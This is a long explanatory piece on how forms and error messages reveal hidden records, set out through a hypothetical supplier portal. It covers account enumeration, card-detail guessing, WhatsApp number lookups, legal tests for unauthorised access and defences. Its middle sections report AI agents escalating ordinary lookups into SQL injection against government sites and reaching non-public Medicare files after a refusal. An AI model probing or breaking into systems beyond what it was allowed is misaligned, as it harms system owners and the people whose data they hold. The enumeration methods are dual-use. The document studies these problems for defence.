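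A safer option is to send the detailed reply only to the address in the supplier's record, wherever the invoice came from. A forger would then never see it. In Zenity's test, by contrast, the agent sent its answer to an address specified in the attacker's email. This option requires Calder to keep its records up to date, and a supplier with a new address gets no help until Calder updates its record. Calder would still have to check that the order belongs to that supplier before mentioning it.

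Finally, Calder could silently discard any email that is misaddressed or looks suspicious. A stranger would learn very little from this, but an honest sender couldn't tell that the email wasn't delivered. Suppose the gasket maker's agent misspells the accounts address, and Calder's server accepts the invoice and deletes it. The agent gets no bounce, so it records the invoice as sent. If Calder normally pays after 30 days, the gasket maker may wait a month before it asks about the payment, and the agent may then send the invoice to the same wrong address again. An early refusal would have exposed the misspelling within seconds.

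## Forms that reveal which records exist

Web forms can reveal which customers have accounts, just as a mail server can reveal which addresses exist. Testing many possible accounts in this way is called account enumeration.

Suppose the gasket maker's bookkeeper can't remember which email address the company used to sign up for Calder's portal, so the agent tries a few likely ones. Three of the portal's forms accept an address from someone who hasn't logged in.

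| Form | Answer if the address has an account | Answer if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Login | Incorrect password | No account with this email address |
| Password reset | We have emailed you a link | No account with this email address |
| Registration | This email address is already in use | Welcome to Calder Pumps |

The agent could use any of these forms to find the right address. But a stranger could just as easily use them to check whether a certain company supplies Calder, and a fraudster who knows it does can write a much more convincing fake invoice.

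### Login and password-reset forms

Even if Calder gave the same message for every address, the status code, length or timing of the reply might still reveal which addresses have accounts. Checking a password takes some computation, so a server that skips this step when there is no account may reply sooner. A password-reset form may take longer to reply for a real account if the server sends the email before replying.

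In *Account Existence Leaks in Estonian Online Services*, Eesmaa (2025) checked 55 popular websites and apps for all these differences. At least one form on each site or app revealed whether an account existed.

| Form | Number tested | Number that revealed accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Login | 51 | 7 |
| Password reset | 50 | 33 |
| Registration | 50 | 50 |
| Change of email address | 34 | 33 |

Of the 123 forms that revealed whether an account existed, 114 did so in an error message shown to the user, and only three did so solely through parts of the reply that users don't see. Eesmaa also found delays that differed by half a second or more on 29 forms, but tested each case only once, so some of those differences may be due to chance.

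Login forms did best, and a much larger study found a similar rate. Al Roomi and Li, in *A Large-Scale Measurement of Website Login Policies*, used an automated tool to collect login error messages from about 31,200 websites. On 19 percent of the sites, the wording revealed whether an account existed. The share was 26.7 percent among the 10,000 most popular sites, perhaps because sites with many users try harder to give helpful feedback.

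OWASP's *Testing for Account Enumeration and Guessable User Account (OTG-IDENT-004)* attributes such leaks to either misconfiguration or a design decision. Al Roomi and Li found that the most common message confirming a username comes from the default settings of WordPress, the software behind many websites, so many site owners may never have chosen to show it.

Figures for login forms alone understate how many services reveal which accounts exist. Maceiras, Salehzadeh Niksirat and colleagues found in *Know their Customers* (2024) that 93.7 percent of 63 popular services were vulnerable to account enumeration. They also found that people are more susceptible to phishing emails that impersonate a service they use.

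### Why registration is the hard case

A login form can answer every failure with "incorrect email or password", because the user is no worse off than before. But if Calder lets suppliers choose their own usernames, its registration form can't hide that a name such as "gaskets" is already taken. If the form pretended to accept the duplicate, the supplier would find out when they tried to log in. Eesmaa concludes that a service with user-chosen usernames can't avoid revealing which ones are taken.

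Forms can more easily hide whether an email address is registered, because they can show everyone the same message and send the real answer to the mailbox, where only its owner will see it. None of the 50 registration forms in Eesmaa's study hid this information.

On 27 of those forms, the server checked the email address before other details, such as password length. A registration that failed for another reason could still reveal an account, and the site sent no email that might have alerted the owner. Of the 55 services, 31 revealed accounts without alerting anyone and had no CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs. One site had a CAPTCHA but checked it only after revealing whether the account existed.

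Some forms disclosed more than whether an account existed. Three Estonian news sites let subscribers share a subscription by entering another person's email address. If that person had an account, the form displayed their full name.

### Payment cards: one detail at a time

One site's forms usually reveal one fact about each person. When many sites check the same record, an outsider can combine their answers. Ali, Arief and colleagues showed this with payment cards in *Does The Online Card Payment Landscape Unwittingly Facilitate Fraud?* (2017), using 389 of the most visited shopping and service websites.

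All these sites asked for a card number and an expiry date, but they differed in what else they checked. Someone who had only a card number could therefore find the expiry date on one group of sites, then use it to find the security code on another.

| What the site checked | Sites | What an outsider could guess there | Most attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card number and expiry date | 26 | Expiry date | 60 |
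| Also the three-digit security code | 291 | Security code | 1,000 |
| Also the address | 25 | Digits of the postcode | Varies |
| 3-D Secure | 47 | Nothing | Not applicable |

With 3-D Secure, the bank that issued the card checks the customer's identity before the payment goes ahead. The other 342 sites were vulnerable. Guessing the date and the code separately takes at most 1,060 attempts, while guessing them together could take 60,000. Calder's three codes are much easier to find one by one for the same reason.

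The merchant's ordinary reply that a payment had or hadn't gone through leaked information about a record, because only the bank knows a card's expiry date and security code. The rules weren't secret, since anyone can see which details a payment page asks for.

Each attempt looked like a customer misreading a card. Most sites allowed six to ten attempts, which would be a sensible limit if there were only one site. But each merchant could count only the attempts on its own site, and the issuing bank didn't see every failed guess.

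The card networks, which connect merchants' payment services to the banks, were better placed to notice the guessing. Mastercard's network detected it after fewer than ten attempts, even when Ali and colleagues spread them over several sites, but Visa's did not. Using only their own cards, the researchers found the expiry date and security code of every Visa card they tested, and made more than 11,000 attempts at security codes without reaching any central limit.

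According to Threatpost, Visa objected that the study didn't take the company's fraud-prevention systems into account. Those systems might well stop many purchases with stolen details, but they didn't stop the researchers from completing a money transfer abroad with details they had recovered this way.

Ali and colleagues notified 36 of the largest vulnerable sites. Four weeks later, eight had changed their payment pages. Six slowed down or limited repeated attempts. The other two began to check the customer's address as well, but the researchers argue that this added no security and gave outsiders two more sites where they could guess addresses.

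The comparison between Visa and Mastercard is about a decade old, and either network may behave differently today. More recent work has found a leak in 3-D Secure, the system that protected 47 sites in the original study. In *The 3DS Oracle*, Faisal and Dibya (2026) examined the first reply that 3-D Secure sends to the customer's side, before any payment. Using one payment provider's system, they compared seven of their own cards with a few neighbouring card numbers. In six of the seven cases, the reply to the real card differed from the replies to its neighbours.

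This leak reveals whether a card number belongs to an account, but not its expiry date or security code. A number that the bank recognises may still belong to a blocked card. The researchers can't tell how common the problem is because they kept their tests small for ethical reasons. But a published Mastercard patent application, which Faisal and Dibya quote, describes fraudsters using such replies to check guessed account numbers, and proposes a model that detects abnormal traffic. As Faisal and Dibya point out, this may catch people who send many guesses but doesn't make the replies less informative.

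### WhatsApp: looking up every phone number

Some systems are designed to reveal which records exist. When someone installs the messaging app WhatsApp and lets it read their address book, the app sends the phone numbers to WhatsApp's servers to check which have accounts. Anyone can add a stranger's number to their address book, so the lookup also reveals whether strangers have accounts.

In *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp*, Gegenhuber, Frenzel and colleagues (2025) generated 63 billion plausible mobile numbers for 245 countries and looked them up on WhatsApp. They used five accounts on a single university server, without trying to hide what they were doing. They expected WhatsApp to block them quickly, but it didn't. Each session could check 7,000 numbers per second, so five sessions could check more than 100 million an hour.

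| Year of study | Numbers tested | Accounts found | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 10 million | 21,095 | Under 2.5 hours |
| 2021 | 50.5 million | 5 million | 34 days |
| 2025 | 63 billion | 3.5 billion | About four months, in several rounds |

The two earlier teams worked through WhatsApp's official app, while Gegenhuber and colleagues queried its servers directly. At their speed, the 2021 study would have taken about half an hour. Only about one number in 18 had an account, but they could check numbers so quickly that the misses hardly mattered.

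A large range of possible numbers gives little protection if the real ones cluster together. Austrian mobile numbers vary in length, which allows for more than 500 billion of them in a country of nine million people. The researchers worked out which blocks were in use, so they had to test only 480 million numbers. Calder's order numbers are sequential, so they would be even easier to find.

WhatsApp's servers revealed whether a record existed with a plain yes or no, not an error message. For many accounts, they also supplied a profile picture and a short personal text that the owner had left public. In countries that ban WhatsApp, such as China and Myanmar, a yes alone could put someone at risk.

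Looking up one number is normal, because every new user's phone does it. But the researchers put up to 50,000 numbers in each request, far more than most people have in their address books. They argue that WhatsApp should have been able to detect lookups covering whole countries.

Meta, which owns WhatsApp, was slow to respond. The researchers had warned in September 2024, before they began the enumeration, that parts of WhatsApp had little or no limit on requests. In April 2025 they reported that large-scale enumeration had been possible, and Meta closed the report as "not applicable". They reopened it two days later. Serious discussions began only at the end of August, after they had sent Meta the paper and a publication date.

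WhatsApp then limited how many different accounts one user can look up, and the researchers confirmed that its countermeasures were working by early October 2025. WhatsApp thanked the researchers, described the data as "basic public information" and acknowledged that the lookups had exceeded its intended limits. It said it had been working on defences before the study. Gegenhuber and colleagues deleted the data before publishing, but they note that others may have collected the same data earlier.

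### Health insurance: codes that name the wrong detail

US clinics routinely check whether a patient's insurance is active. Their software sends the insurer an eligibility request with details such as the patient's name, birth date and member number. If the details match a record, the insurer returns the patient's coverage. Otherwise, it returns one or more standard rejection codes.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS, 2025), the federal agency that runs the Medicare programme for older and disabled people, explains when its system returns each code.

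| Code | Reason for the rejection |
|---|---|
| 71 | The birth date doesn't match the one in Medicare's database |
| 72 | The member number is missing, has the wrong length or matches nobody |
| 73 | The last name is missing, or either name is too long or doesn't match |

Codes 72 and 73 can result from a format rule or from a check against the insurer's records, but a sender who has filled in every field properly can usually tell which. Code 71 always concerns a record. *Requests for Interpretation*, from X12, the body that maintains the standard, explains that an insurer may return code 71 when the patient's name matches a record but the birth date does not. Someone who receives this code therefore learns that the date is wrong and that the insurer has probably found the person.

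Clinics need this detail because patients' data often contains small errors. CAQH CORE (2011), a set of industry rules for these transactions, cites a 2006 study in which providers received a valid response to only 82.5 percent of their first requests. The most common rejection, at 9.2 percent of requests, was "patient not found", which doesn't show a receptionist whether to check the name, the date or the number. Only 0.1 percent of requests came back with the code for a wrong birth date. CAQH CORE therefore requires insurers that reject a request to report each error they detect and return the relevant details so the clinic can see what to correct.

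Under the standard, each of these three rejections also comes with the follow-up code "C". In *AAA Error Codes Requests and Possible Resolutions*, Optum, a company that passes such requests between clinics and insurers, translates that code in a similar rejection as an instruction to correct the detail and resubmit. An insurer should therefore expect an honest clinic to send a second request with a different birth date. In the 2006 study, about one request in six failed the first time, so a single failure was no reason for suspicion.

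This case comes from published standards, while the payment-card and WhatsApp cases come from experiments. The standards show what the codes can reveal, but not whether anyone has misused them. Medicare limits the risk by accepting requests only from registered organisations and requiring a member number and a last name in each request, so nobody can look up a person by name alone.

The reply to a successful guess could still do much more harm than a rejection code. Besides coverage, Medicare's reply can include a date of death, or a note that coverage is inactive because the person is in custody or has been deported.

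### What an AI agent changes

The payment-card and WhatsApp researchers used ordinary scripts. An AI agent would have added little to the lookups themselves, because a script can read a yes or no, and running a language model 7,000 times a second would be very expensive. An agent could write such a script, but the script would then do the testing.

Agents probably matter more when there are many different forms and only a few questions for each. Handling that variety used to take a lot of preparation. Al Roomi and Li labelled 2,800 websites by hand, chose keywords and trained several classifiers to build a tool that could recognise forms and detect whether a login had worked. It still created test accounts on only about 45,000 of the 359,000 sites where it found a login page.

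A language model can work out what to enter in a form without separate preparation for each site. In *SpiderSapien* (2026), a crawler and security scanner passes unfamiliar forms to a model with one general prompt and six simple examples. The model returns a list of fields and realistic values, and the software enters them. This doesn't show how well an agent could tell from the replies which accounts exist.

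Eesmaa tried agents for that purpose but gave up on them because they were inconsistent, struggled with complicated pages and CAPTCHAs, and cost tens of cents per step. Eesmaa went through the 55 services by hand instead. Agents have improved a lot since then, so this is weak evidence of what they can do now.

At the old price of 30 cents a step, with five steps a form, checking one person on 55 services would have cost about 80 dollars. That is too much per person for someone testing millions of addresses, but not for a stalker or blackmailer with a single target. Agents therefore probably help more with profiling one person across many services than with copying one service's customer list. No study cited here has measured either effect.

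Agents can also understand replies that a keyword search would miss, as ASTRA did with error messages. If a registration form replies "Perhaps you've been here before?", a language model will probably recognise that the address has an account. But ASTRA used this ability to make valid requests, not to find people's records, so applying it to registration forms is also an inference.

An agent with an innocent task might also discover an account by accident. The gasket maker's agent, still looking for the company's old login, might find a former employee's personal email address in an old message and enter it in Calder's password-reset form. If the form shows a message that a link has been sent, the agent learns that this person has an account with Calder, perhaps through a new employer. The former employee also receives a password-reset email they didn't request.

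## When repeated attempts become unauthorised probing

Calder lets anyone use its password-reset form, so the gasket maker's agent broke no rule when it entered a former employee's address there. If it had then entered a thousand strangers' addresses, Calder would have good reason to complain, even though the form would have treated each address the same way. Somewhere between these two cases, use of the form becomes unauthorised probing.

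### Five steps from correction to attack

The table orders inputs to Calder's portal by how far they depart from what Calder expects a supplier to send.

| Step | Example | What the agent gains if it works |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting an input | It misread a digit in its own order number and retypes it from the scan | An accepted invoice |
| Exploring documented options | It tries every order status in the portal's menu | A list of its own orders |
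| Testing undocumented values | It enters a currency that Calder's manual doesn't mention | A rule that Calder never published |
| Enumerating records | It enters order numbers 20877, 20878 and so on | Knowledge of other suppliers' orders |
| Sending inputs meant to break a check | It writes text in a field that the database may mistake for a command | Data that the check protects |

The first two steps are ordinary use. At the third, the agent is no longer following the manual, but it can learn only about a rule, and an honest bookkeeper who bills in Canadian dollars would send the same input. Enumeration is more serious because the answers are about other companies. The last step goes beyond probing because the agent tries to stop a check from working.

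An agent can move up the steps in the table without any change in its task. If a documented value fails, the obvious next thing to try is an undocumented one, and the later steps follow in the same way.

### The Department of Education requests

Something like this may have happened in June 2026. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu et al., 2026), a report from the AI research lab Transluce, examines requests that a Portuguese web archive had stored. On 17 June, agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website that publishes civil rights statistics about schools.

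The requests match a question in DeepSearchQA, a Google benchmark that tests how well agents find obscure facts online. The question is which of four southern states had the highest ratio of school counsellors to students reported as victims of race-related harassment or bullying in 2017–2018. The website uses separate numbers for the school year, the statistic and the state. Someone who knew the right numbers could probably answer the question with eight requests, covering two statistics for each state.

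The agents had to work out the numbers, and they often found the one for the school year by trying numbers in order. This is closer to testing undocumented values than to enumeration, because the numbers stand for school years, not people, and the Department could publish the whole list without exposing anyone.

Then, for about 40 seconds, the site received state numbers that an ordinary visitor would have no reason to enter. Next came a basic SQL injection attempt, which was meant to get past the site's normal filters but failed. Cable and colleagues found no case in their data of agents obtaining non-public information. On 25 September they told the Department about the attempt, and a spokesperson said the Department had observed no impact on its services.

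### What the logs cannot show

The report lists nine odd requests from those 40 seconds. Four of them asked for two states at once, a sensible thing to try when a question compares four states. The agents could also have been testing how the site handles unexpected input, in preparation for the injection. Cable and colleagues raise that possibility for one of the requests, but they consider the purpose of the series unclear without the agents' reasoning, which the logs don't record.

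It is also unclear whether the site's replies guided each step. The archive's timestamps show six odd requests within nine seconds, a pause of 21 seconds, three more requests within five seconds, and the injection attempt two seconds after that. An agent that read the replies to one batch before writing the next would produce this pattern, but a script with a slow connection could too. At the day's average rate, more than 80 other requests would have reached the site during those 37 seconds, so the ten requests may not all have come from the same agent. If the replies didn't influence the requests, the case isn't an example of inference from error messages.

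The evidence about who ran the agents is incomplete as well. More than 10,000 of the requests, roughly one in twenty, included a tag beginning with "oai", and 99.6 percent of those fit the benchmark question. This suggests a link to OpenAI, but senders can write anything in a tag. The archived addresses of the injection attempt and the nine requests before it have no such tag.

*AI Agents Aimed SQL Injection at US and Canadian Government Sites* (Kovacs, 2026) fairly reports that the researchers linked some of the agents to OpenAI, but the Education Week headline *OpenAI's Models Probed Websites of Department of Education, Other Agencies* (2026) presents the link as a fact.

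Cable and colleagues also describe a similar case at Library and Archives Canada, a federal agency. They do not confidently attribute those attempts to OpenAI, though the tactics resemble earlier activity that they do attribute to the company.

### Where to draw the line

Intent is hard to use as a test for agents, although it separates a confused bookkeeper from a fraudster. Whoever gave the agents the school question apparently wanted a statistic that anyone may look up. Judged by that purpose, all 200,000 requests were innocent, even the injection attempt. The agents' own aims might be a better guide, but the logs don't show what they were. Agents can also misjudge their situation. On the UN statistics site, they acted as if a filter was blocking them when there was none.

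A more serious incident in Australia began with an innocent task. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that in June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one government health agency and turned to another agency's Medicare statistics portal. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent tried different techniques and gained access to public and non-public files, though investigators had found no evidence that the files included personal information.

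The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* concludes that the government's procedures were well designed for malicious activity but not for identifying and responding to a new kind of incident like this one.

The number of requests an agent sends doesn't reliably show whether its probing is unauthorised, although it is easier to measure than intent. At the Department of Education, the request most clearly out of bounds was one of more than 200,000. At Library and Archives Canada, agents looking for divorce records from 1905 to 1911 sent only 899 requests, and 13 of those carried attacks. A limit of 1,000 requests would have stopped none of those attacks, but it would have stopped most of the harmless traffic at the Department of Education. Volume still matters, because a thousand guesses at order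 numbers reveal more than one guess and cost Calder more to process.

An owner can settle many cases in advance by stating what it allows. Suppose Calder's terms tell suppliers to enter only order numbers that Calder has sent them. The gasket maker's agent can then check each number before submitting it, and even one guess would break the rule. Cable and colleagues found that agents sometimes violated explicit usage policies on government sites, but they don't cite such a policy in their account of the school statistics. Many owners never write a policy that covers guessing, but an injection attempt is unauthorised even if the terms don't mention it.

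Finally, attempts could be judged by what the agent obtains. By that standard, the injection attempt was harmless, but only because the site's defences held. An agent also can't use this standard to decide whether to send a request, because it doesn't know the result yet.

A more helpful test, which an agent can apply before sending an input, is whether the owner would willingly give this sender what the input would obtain if it worked. The right number for a school year leads to statistics that the Department publishes for everyone. Order number 20877 may reveal a fact about another supplier that Calder would refuse to tell the gasket maker over the phone. A successful injection could expose anything in the database.

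This works less well for undocumented values, because the agent may not know what a successful attempt would do. An unfamiliar number in a field might stand for a currency or a customer. The agent then has to look for the owner's terms or ask somebody.

### Does a public interface invite any input?

Someone might object that an owner who doesn't want strange inputs shouldn't put a form on the internet. The argument can be set out in steps:

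1. An owner who opens a form to the public permits anyone to send it inputs.
2. The form's validation rules decide which inputs have any effect, so the owner keeps control.
3. The owner hasn't published all the rules, so senders can discover them only by trying.
4. A refused input changes nothing and costs the owner next to nothing.
5. Senders may therefore try any input, and the owner is responsible for what the answers reveal.

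This is a good defence of corrections and of most undocumented values. Calder can hardly blame suppliers for breaking rules it never told them about.

The argument depends on the owner keeping control, so it fails for injection, which is an attempt to override the validation rules. Getting past a check is not enough to show permission, since otherwise every successful break-in would be authorised.

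Enumeration is a problem for the claim that a refused input changes nothing. When the portal answers "Order belongs to another supplier", Calder's records stay the same, but the sender learns something about that supplier's business. Calder, not the other supplier, chose to run a portal that gives such answers.

The opposing view is that a refusal withdraws permission:

1. A sender needs the owner's permission to use a system.
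2. A refusal tells the sender that the owner doesn't permit what it is doing.
3. A sender that continues therefore knows that it lacks permission.
4. Any further attempt is unauthorised.

In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a US federal appeals court held that a platform may revoke a company's access even if users have shared their passwords with that company. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that access that continues after a cease-and-desist letter is then unauthorised.

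But a refusal can withdraw permission only for what it covers, and a rejection message rarely orders the sender to stop altogether, as a cease-and-desist letter does. Some messages reject only a value. "Supplier number must have six digits" implies that the sender may try again, and health insurers use the follow-up code to tell the clinic to correct the detail and resubmit. "Order belongs to another supplier" rejects the use of a particular record, so the gasket maker's agent should leave that order alone but may keep looking for its own. Only a message such as "Stop sending automated requests" bars the sender from making any further automated attempts.

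This gives owners a reason not to make every message vague. If Calder answers "rejected" to everything, it can't easily accuse a supplier of ignoring a warning it never gave. Ignoring a warning is harder to excuse when an agent does it than when older software does, because an agent can understand a written request to stop.

The Australian case shows a limit of this view. The two agencies ran separate systems, so the first agency's refusals didn't withdraw any permission the second had given. The agent's access to the Medicare portal was unauthorised because of how it got the non-public files, and it would have been just as unauthorised without any refusals that day.

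### The law in the United States

The main US law on this subject, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), prohibits obtaining information by intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. It also covers attempts, so a failed injection isn't automatically lawful.

The leading case is *Van Buren v. United States*, from June 2021. According to Lawfare, a legal publication, Nathan Van Buren was a police officer who used a government database for personal reasons after being told to use it only for work. The Supreme Court ruled in his favour by six votes to three. In the majority opinion, quoted by Project DISCO, Justice Barrett called the test "a gates-up-or-down inquiry", meaning that it depends on whether someone can enter a system or an area within it, regardless of their purpose.

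The majority worried that the government's broader reading would criminalise everyday computer use. According to the Federalist Society, the three dissenting judges relied partly on ordinary principles of property law.

Under this test, a bad motive doesn't make it illegal to use an open form. Injection is an attempt to get past a closed gate. Enumeration is harder to classify, because an agent that enters 20877 on Calder's portal never opens the order. It only reads a response the portal would show any supplier.

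Calder's written terms might make the attempts unauthorised, but ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law* notes that the Court left open whether a gate has to be technical. If a written rule can be a gate, "enter only order numbers that Calder has sent you" may close one. Otherwise, Calder needs a login or some other barrier in the software.

*Amazon v. Perplexity* concerns an owner that didn't want agents on its site at all. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an AI assistant that can shop on Amazon for its users. Before the browser's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products would not be authorised to use the store, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon sued in November 2025.

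In March 2026, a district court ruled that Amazon was likely to win its case against Perplexity and granted a preliminary injunction. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State, Federal Law* (2026) explains that the court considered the Perplexity assistant's access unauthorised because Amazon had not agreed to it, regardless of what users had permitted.

The Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction on 4 August. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) calls it the first federal appeals court to consider how the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) applies to AI agents. The judges concluded that the users, rather than Perplexity, had probably accessed Amazon's computers. McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) quotes the opinion as calling the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory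 purposes". The judges didn't decide that users can overrule Amazon, but they were concerned that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability.

On 10 September, the appeals court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block Perplexity and left the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The ruling covers only "access" under this law and a similar Californian one, on the facts before the court. The court distinguished *Power Ventures* without overturning it, and left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, such as tort law. It added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

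In comments on McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, sees a difficult trade-off in letting site owners enforce such terms. Amazon had made its wishes clear, and owners need some legal power to keep out hostile visitors. But they tend to claim more power than they need, and people could get into legal trouble for visiting a site without first studying its rules.

The ruling suggests that if the gasket maker's agent enumerates Calder's orders, the law may treat the gasket maker as the one who accessed the portal. The gasket maker couldn't then simply blame the agent or its developer. An AI company that runs its own agents for training or testing has no customer in between, so by the same reasoning the company itself would be the user.

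The CFAA requires intentional access, but perhaps nobody at the company behind the Department of Education requests intended the injection attempt or even knew about it. The Ninth Circuit had no reason to consider such a case, because Perplexity's users had asked the assistant to shop.

Australia may address the problem with new laws. After the Medicare breach, its prime minister asked for advice on whether anyone had committed an offence. The government now plans a dedicated AI regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

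## How to reduce what error messages reveal

Calder can change its portal so that probing reveals less, without waiting for a court to decide who may probe it. Most such changes also make the portal harder for honest suppliers and their agents to use, so Calder has to work out what each change would protect.

### A generic message with a reference number

Calder could show the same message for every refused invoice, such as "We can't accept this invoice. Please contact Accounts and quote reference K7QX-42M9." The portal would store the reference in an internal log with the rule that failed and the record involved, so a clerk could look up the cause.

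OWASP's *7.4.1 A generic message is shown when an unexpected error occurs*, from an older version of its web application checklist, calls for a generic message when an error is unexpected or security-sensitive. OWASP's *Handle all Errors and Exceptions* adds that software should refuse access by default if a security check breaks down.

A generic message would protect Calder's three codes well but do almost nothing to protect its approval limit. The main drawback is the extra staff time. If the portal refuses 1,000 invoices a month and a clerk spends five minutes explaining each refusal, Calder needs 83 hours of work a month to give explanations the portal used to provide automatically. The clerk also has to check who is calling, or a stranger with a reference number could get the same details by phone. The reference numbers should be random, or they would reveal how many invoices Calder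 refuses, much as its case numbers reveal how many cases it opens.

### Equal status codes, lengths and delays

A generic error message does little good if another feature of the response, such as its timing, reveals the cause. Some login pages respond faster when the account doesn't exist. To prevent this, OWASP's *Authentication Cheat Sheet* recommends hashing the password before looking up the username, so that every failed login involves the same work.

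Password resets can have the same problem. Almazroa's *Document possible email address enumeration in PasswordResetView* reported that Django, a popular website framework, replied more slowly when an email address had an account. Django's developers treated this as a documentation change, which leaves each site to fix the problem itself. OWASP's *Forgot Password Cheat Sheet* suggests following the same steps for every address or doing the slow work in the background.

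Random delays offer limited protection because a sender can average them out. Suppose replies take 20 milliseconds longer for a real account, and the random delays have a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds. After about 200 replies for each of two addresses, the difference between the averages would be twice the typical random error. Random delays work better with an attempt limit, which makes it hard to get 200 replies. Calder could also send every reply exactly half a second after the request arrives. This would hide the difference completely if no case takes longer than that, but everyone would wait as long as the slowest case.

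Status codes should match too, but they should all be failure codes. If Calder returned a success code for every invoice to hide the difference, suppliers whose software reads only the code would not find out when an invoice failed.

### Checking who is asking before checking the records

The portal searched all of Calder's orders and checked the owner afterwards, so its error message revealed to the gasket maker that order 20875 belonged to another supplier. The portal could instead search only the logged-in supplier's orders. It would then find nothing whether the order was missing or belonged to someone else, and the error message would be the same in both cases.

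| Problem | Original answer | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier number has four digits | Supplier number must have six digits | None, because the portal takes the number from the login |
| Order doesn't exist | Order number not found | Not found among your orders |
| Order is another supplier's | Order belongs to another supplier | Not found among your orders |
| Amount is too high | Amount exceeds open balance by more than 5% | The same |

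Suppliers lose out when Calder has filed their orders wrongly, for example when a buyer entered order 20931 under the gasket maker's old number. Calder can help them by adding a sentence such as "If we sent you this order, please contact the buyer named on it instead of resubmitting the invoice." The advice is the same for missing and hidden orders, so it doesn't reveal whether an order exists, and it could have saved the agent three useless attempts.

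The last row of the table stays the same because the order is the gasket maker's own. The portal can explain more once it has verified who is asking. MITRE recommends giving details that are useful to the intended audience and to nobody else, and a verified supplier is the intended audience only for its own orders.

More detailed answers make a supplier's login more valuable to a thief. OWASP considers multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, by far the best defence against most password attacks. It cites a Microsoft analysis suggesting that this would have stopped 99.9 percent of account compromises. But if the code goes to the bookkeeper's phone, the gasket maker's agent can't log in either. Calder could give the agent its own credential that lets it submit invoices but not change the bank account.

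### Confirming through a second channel

Calder's password-reset and registration forms have to respond to people who haven't logged in. The table shows what each form could display on screen and what it could email instead.

| Form | Text on the screen | Email if the address has an account | Email if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password reset | If this address has an account, we will email a reset link | Reset link | None |
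| Registration | We have emailed you the next step | A note that the account already exists | Activation link |

This is close to what OWASP recommends. Its examples of bad replies include "This user ID is already in use" and "We just sent you a password reset link". Calder's forms now display similar messages.

The bookkeeper who enters the wrong address now waits for an email that never comes. A stranger can also fill someone's inbox with reset emails, so OWASP recommends limiting reset requests for each account. It advises against locking the account in response, because anyone who knew a supplier's address could then lock that supplier out. The site should not change the account until someone uses a valid reset link.

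Some forms, such as those on which users choose their own usernames, can't use a second channel. OWASP suggests a CAPTCHA for these but acknowledges that automated techniques can solve many CAPTCHAs. For Calder, a CAPTCHA might stop the gasket maker's well-behaved agent but let through an attacker who has paid for a solving service.

### What an attempt limit buys

An attempt limit caps how many inputs a sender may try, or how many tries one record may receive. Suppose Calder allows five invoices in total, and its approval limit, which the agent doesn't know, is 5,000 dollars. The agent first bills 5,001 dollars, which the portal refuses. It then bills 2,501, 3,751, 4,376 and 4,688 dollars, and the portal accepts all four. The agent has narrowed the approval limit from 10,000 possible values to 313, between 4,688 and 5,000 dollars.

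That is enough for many purposes. For example, a fraudster who wants to stay below the limit can bill 4,688 dollars and give up at most 312 dollars.

A limit of five attempts a day only delays the sender, who can try again the next day. The table shows the worst cases for the approval limit and the three codes.

| Hidden value | What the portal reports | Attempts | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval limit | Accepted or refused | 14 | 3 |
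| Three codes | Every wrong field | 100 | 20 |
| Three codes | The first wrong field | 298 | 60 |
| Three codes | One message for any error | 1,000,000 | 200,000 |

So the same limit delays one discovery by three days and another by more than 500 years. An attempt limit works best when each refusal reveals very little, so it is useful alongside generic messages but a poor substitute for them.

OWASP also describes a delay that starts at, say, one second after the first failed login and doubles with each further failure. An honest user who makes three mistakes waits seven seconds in total, while someone trying codes would wait 34 years in total after 30 failures. Searching for an invoice limit by repeatedly halving the range takes so few attempts that even 13 refusals in a row would add only about two and a quarter hours, or less if an accepted invoice resets the delay.

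### What to count, and where

OWASP recommends counting failed logins for each account, not each network address, because an attacker can use many addresses. Counting failed attempts for each record would also have helped against the payment-card guessing, where every attempt targeted the same card. But it does nothing against enumeration, which may try each order number only once, so Calder also needs a count for each supplier.

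Counting failed attempts on each record can also hurt the record's owner. If five wrong invoices lock an order, a competitor who has a login and learns the gasket maker's order number could stop the gasket maker from getting paid. Calder can prevent this by counting only attempts from the supplier that owns the order. For login pages, OWASP suggests letting the owner back in through the password-reset email even while the account is locked.

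That suggestion matters because OWASP also recommends that a locked account produce the same error as a wrong password. If the system didn't follow the suggestion, a locked-out bookkeeper who remembered the right password would keep entering it and getting refused, and an agent would probably do the same.

Calder should limit how many different order numbers an agent can submit, rather than how many invoices. An agent learns almost nothing by resending the same invoice ten times after a timeout, but it learns a fact from each different order number it tries. WhatsApp's new limit similarly restricts how many different accounts one user can look up.

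The count also has to include attempts through every route to the same record. If the portal allows five attempts and the invoice inbox allows five more, the real limit is ten. Calder can easily combine its own counts, but separate companies need an intermediary that monitors attempts across all of them, as Mastercard's network did when it detected guesses spread over several shops. The drawback is that the intermediary has to collect data about many innocent customers.

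### Rules that should not need to be secret

The approval limit is so hard to protect that it is worth asking why Calder needs to hide it. Presumably a manager checks invoices above the limit, and someone who knows it could avoid that check by splitting a false bill for 9,000 dollars into two for 4,500.

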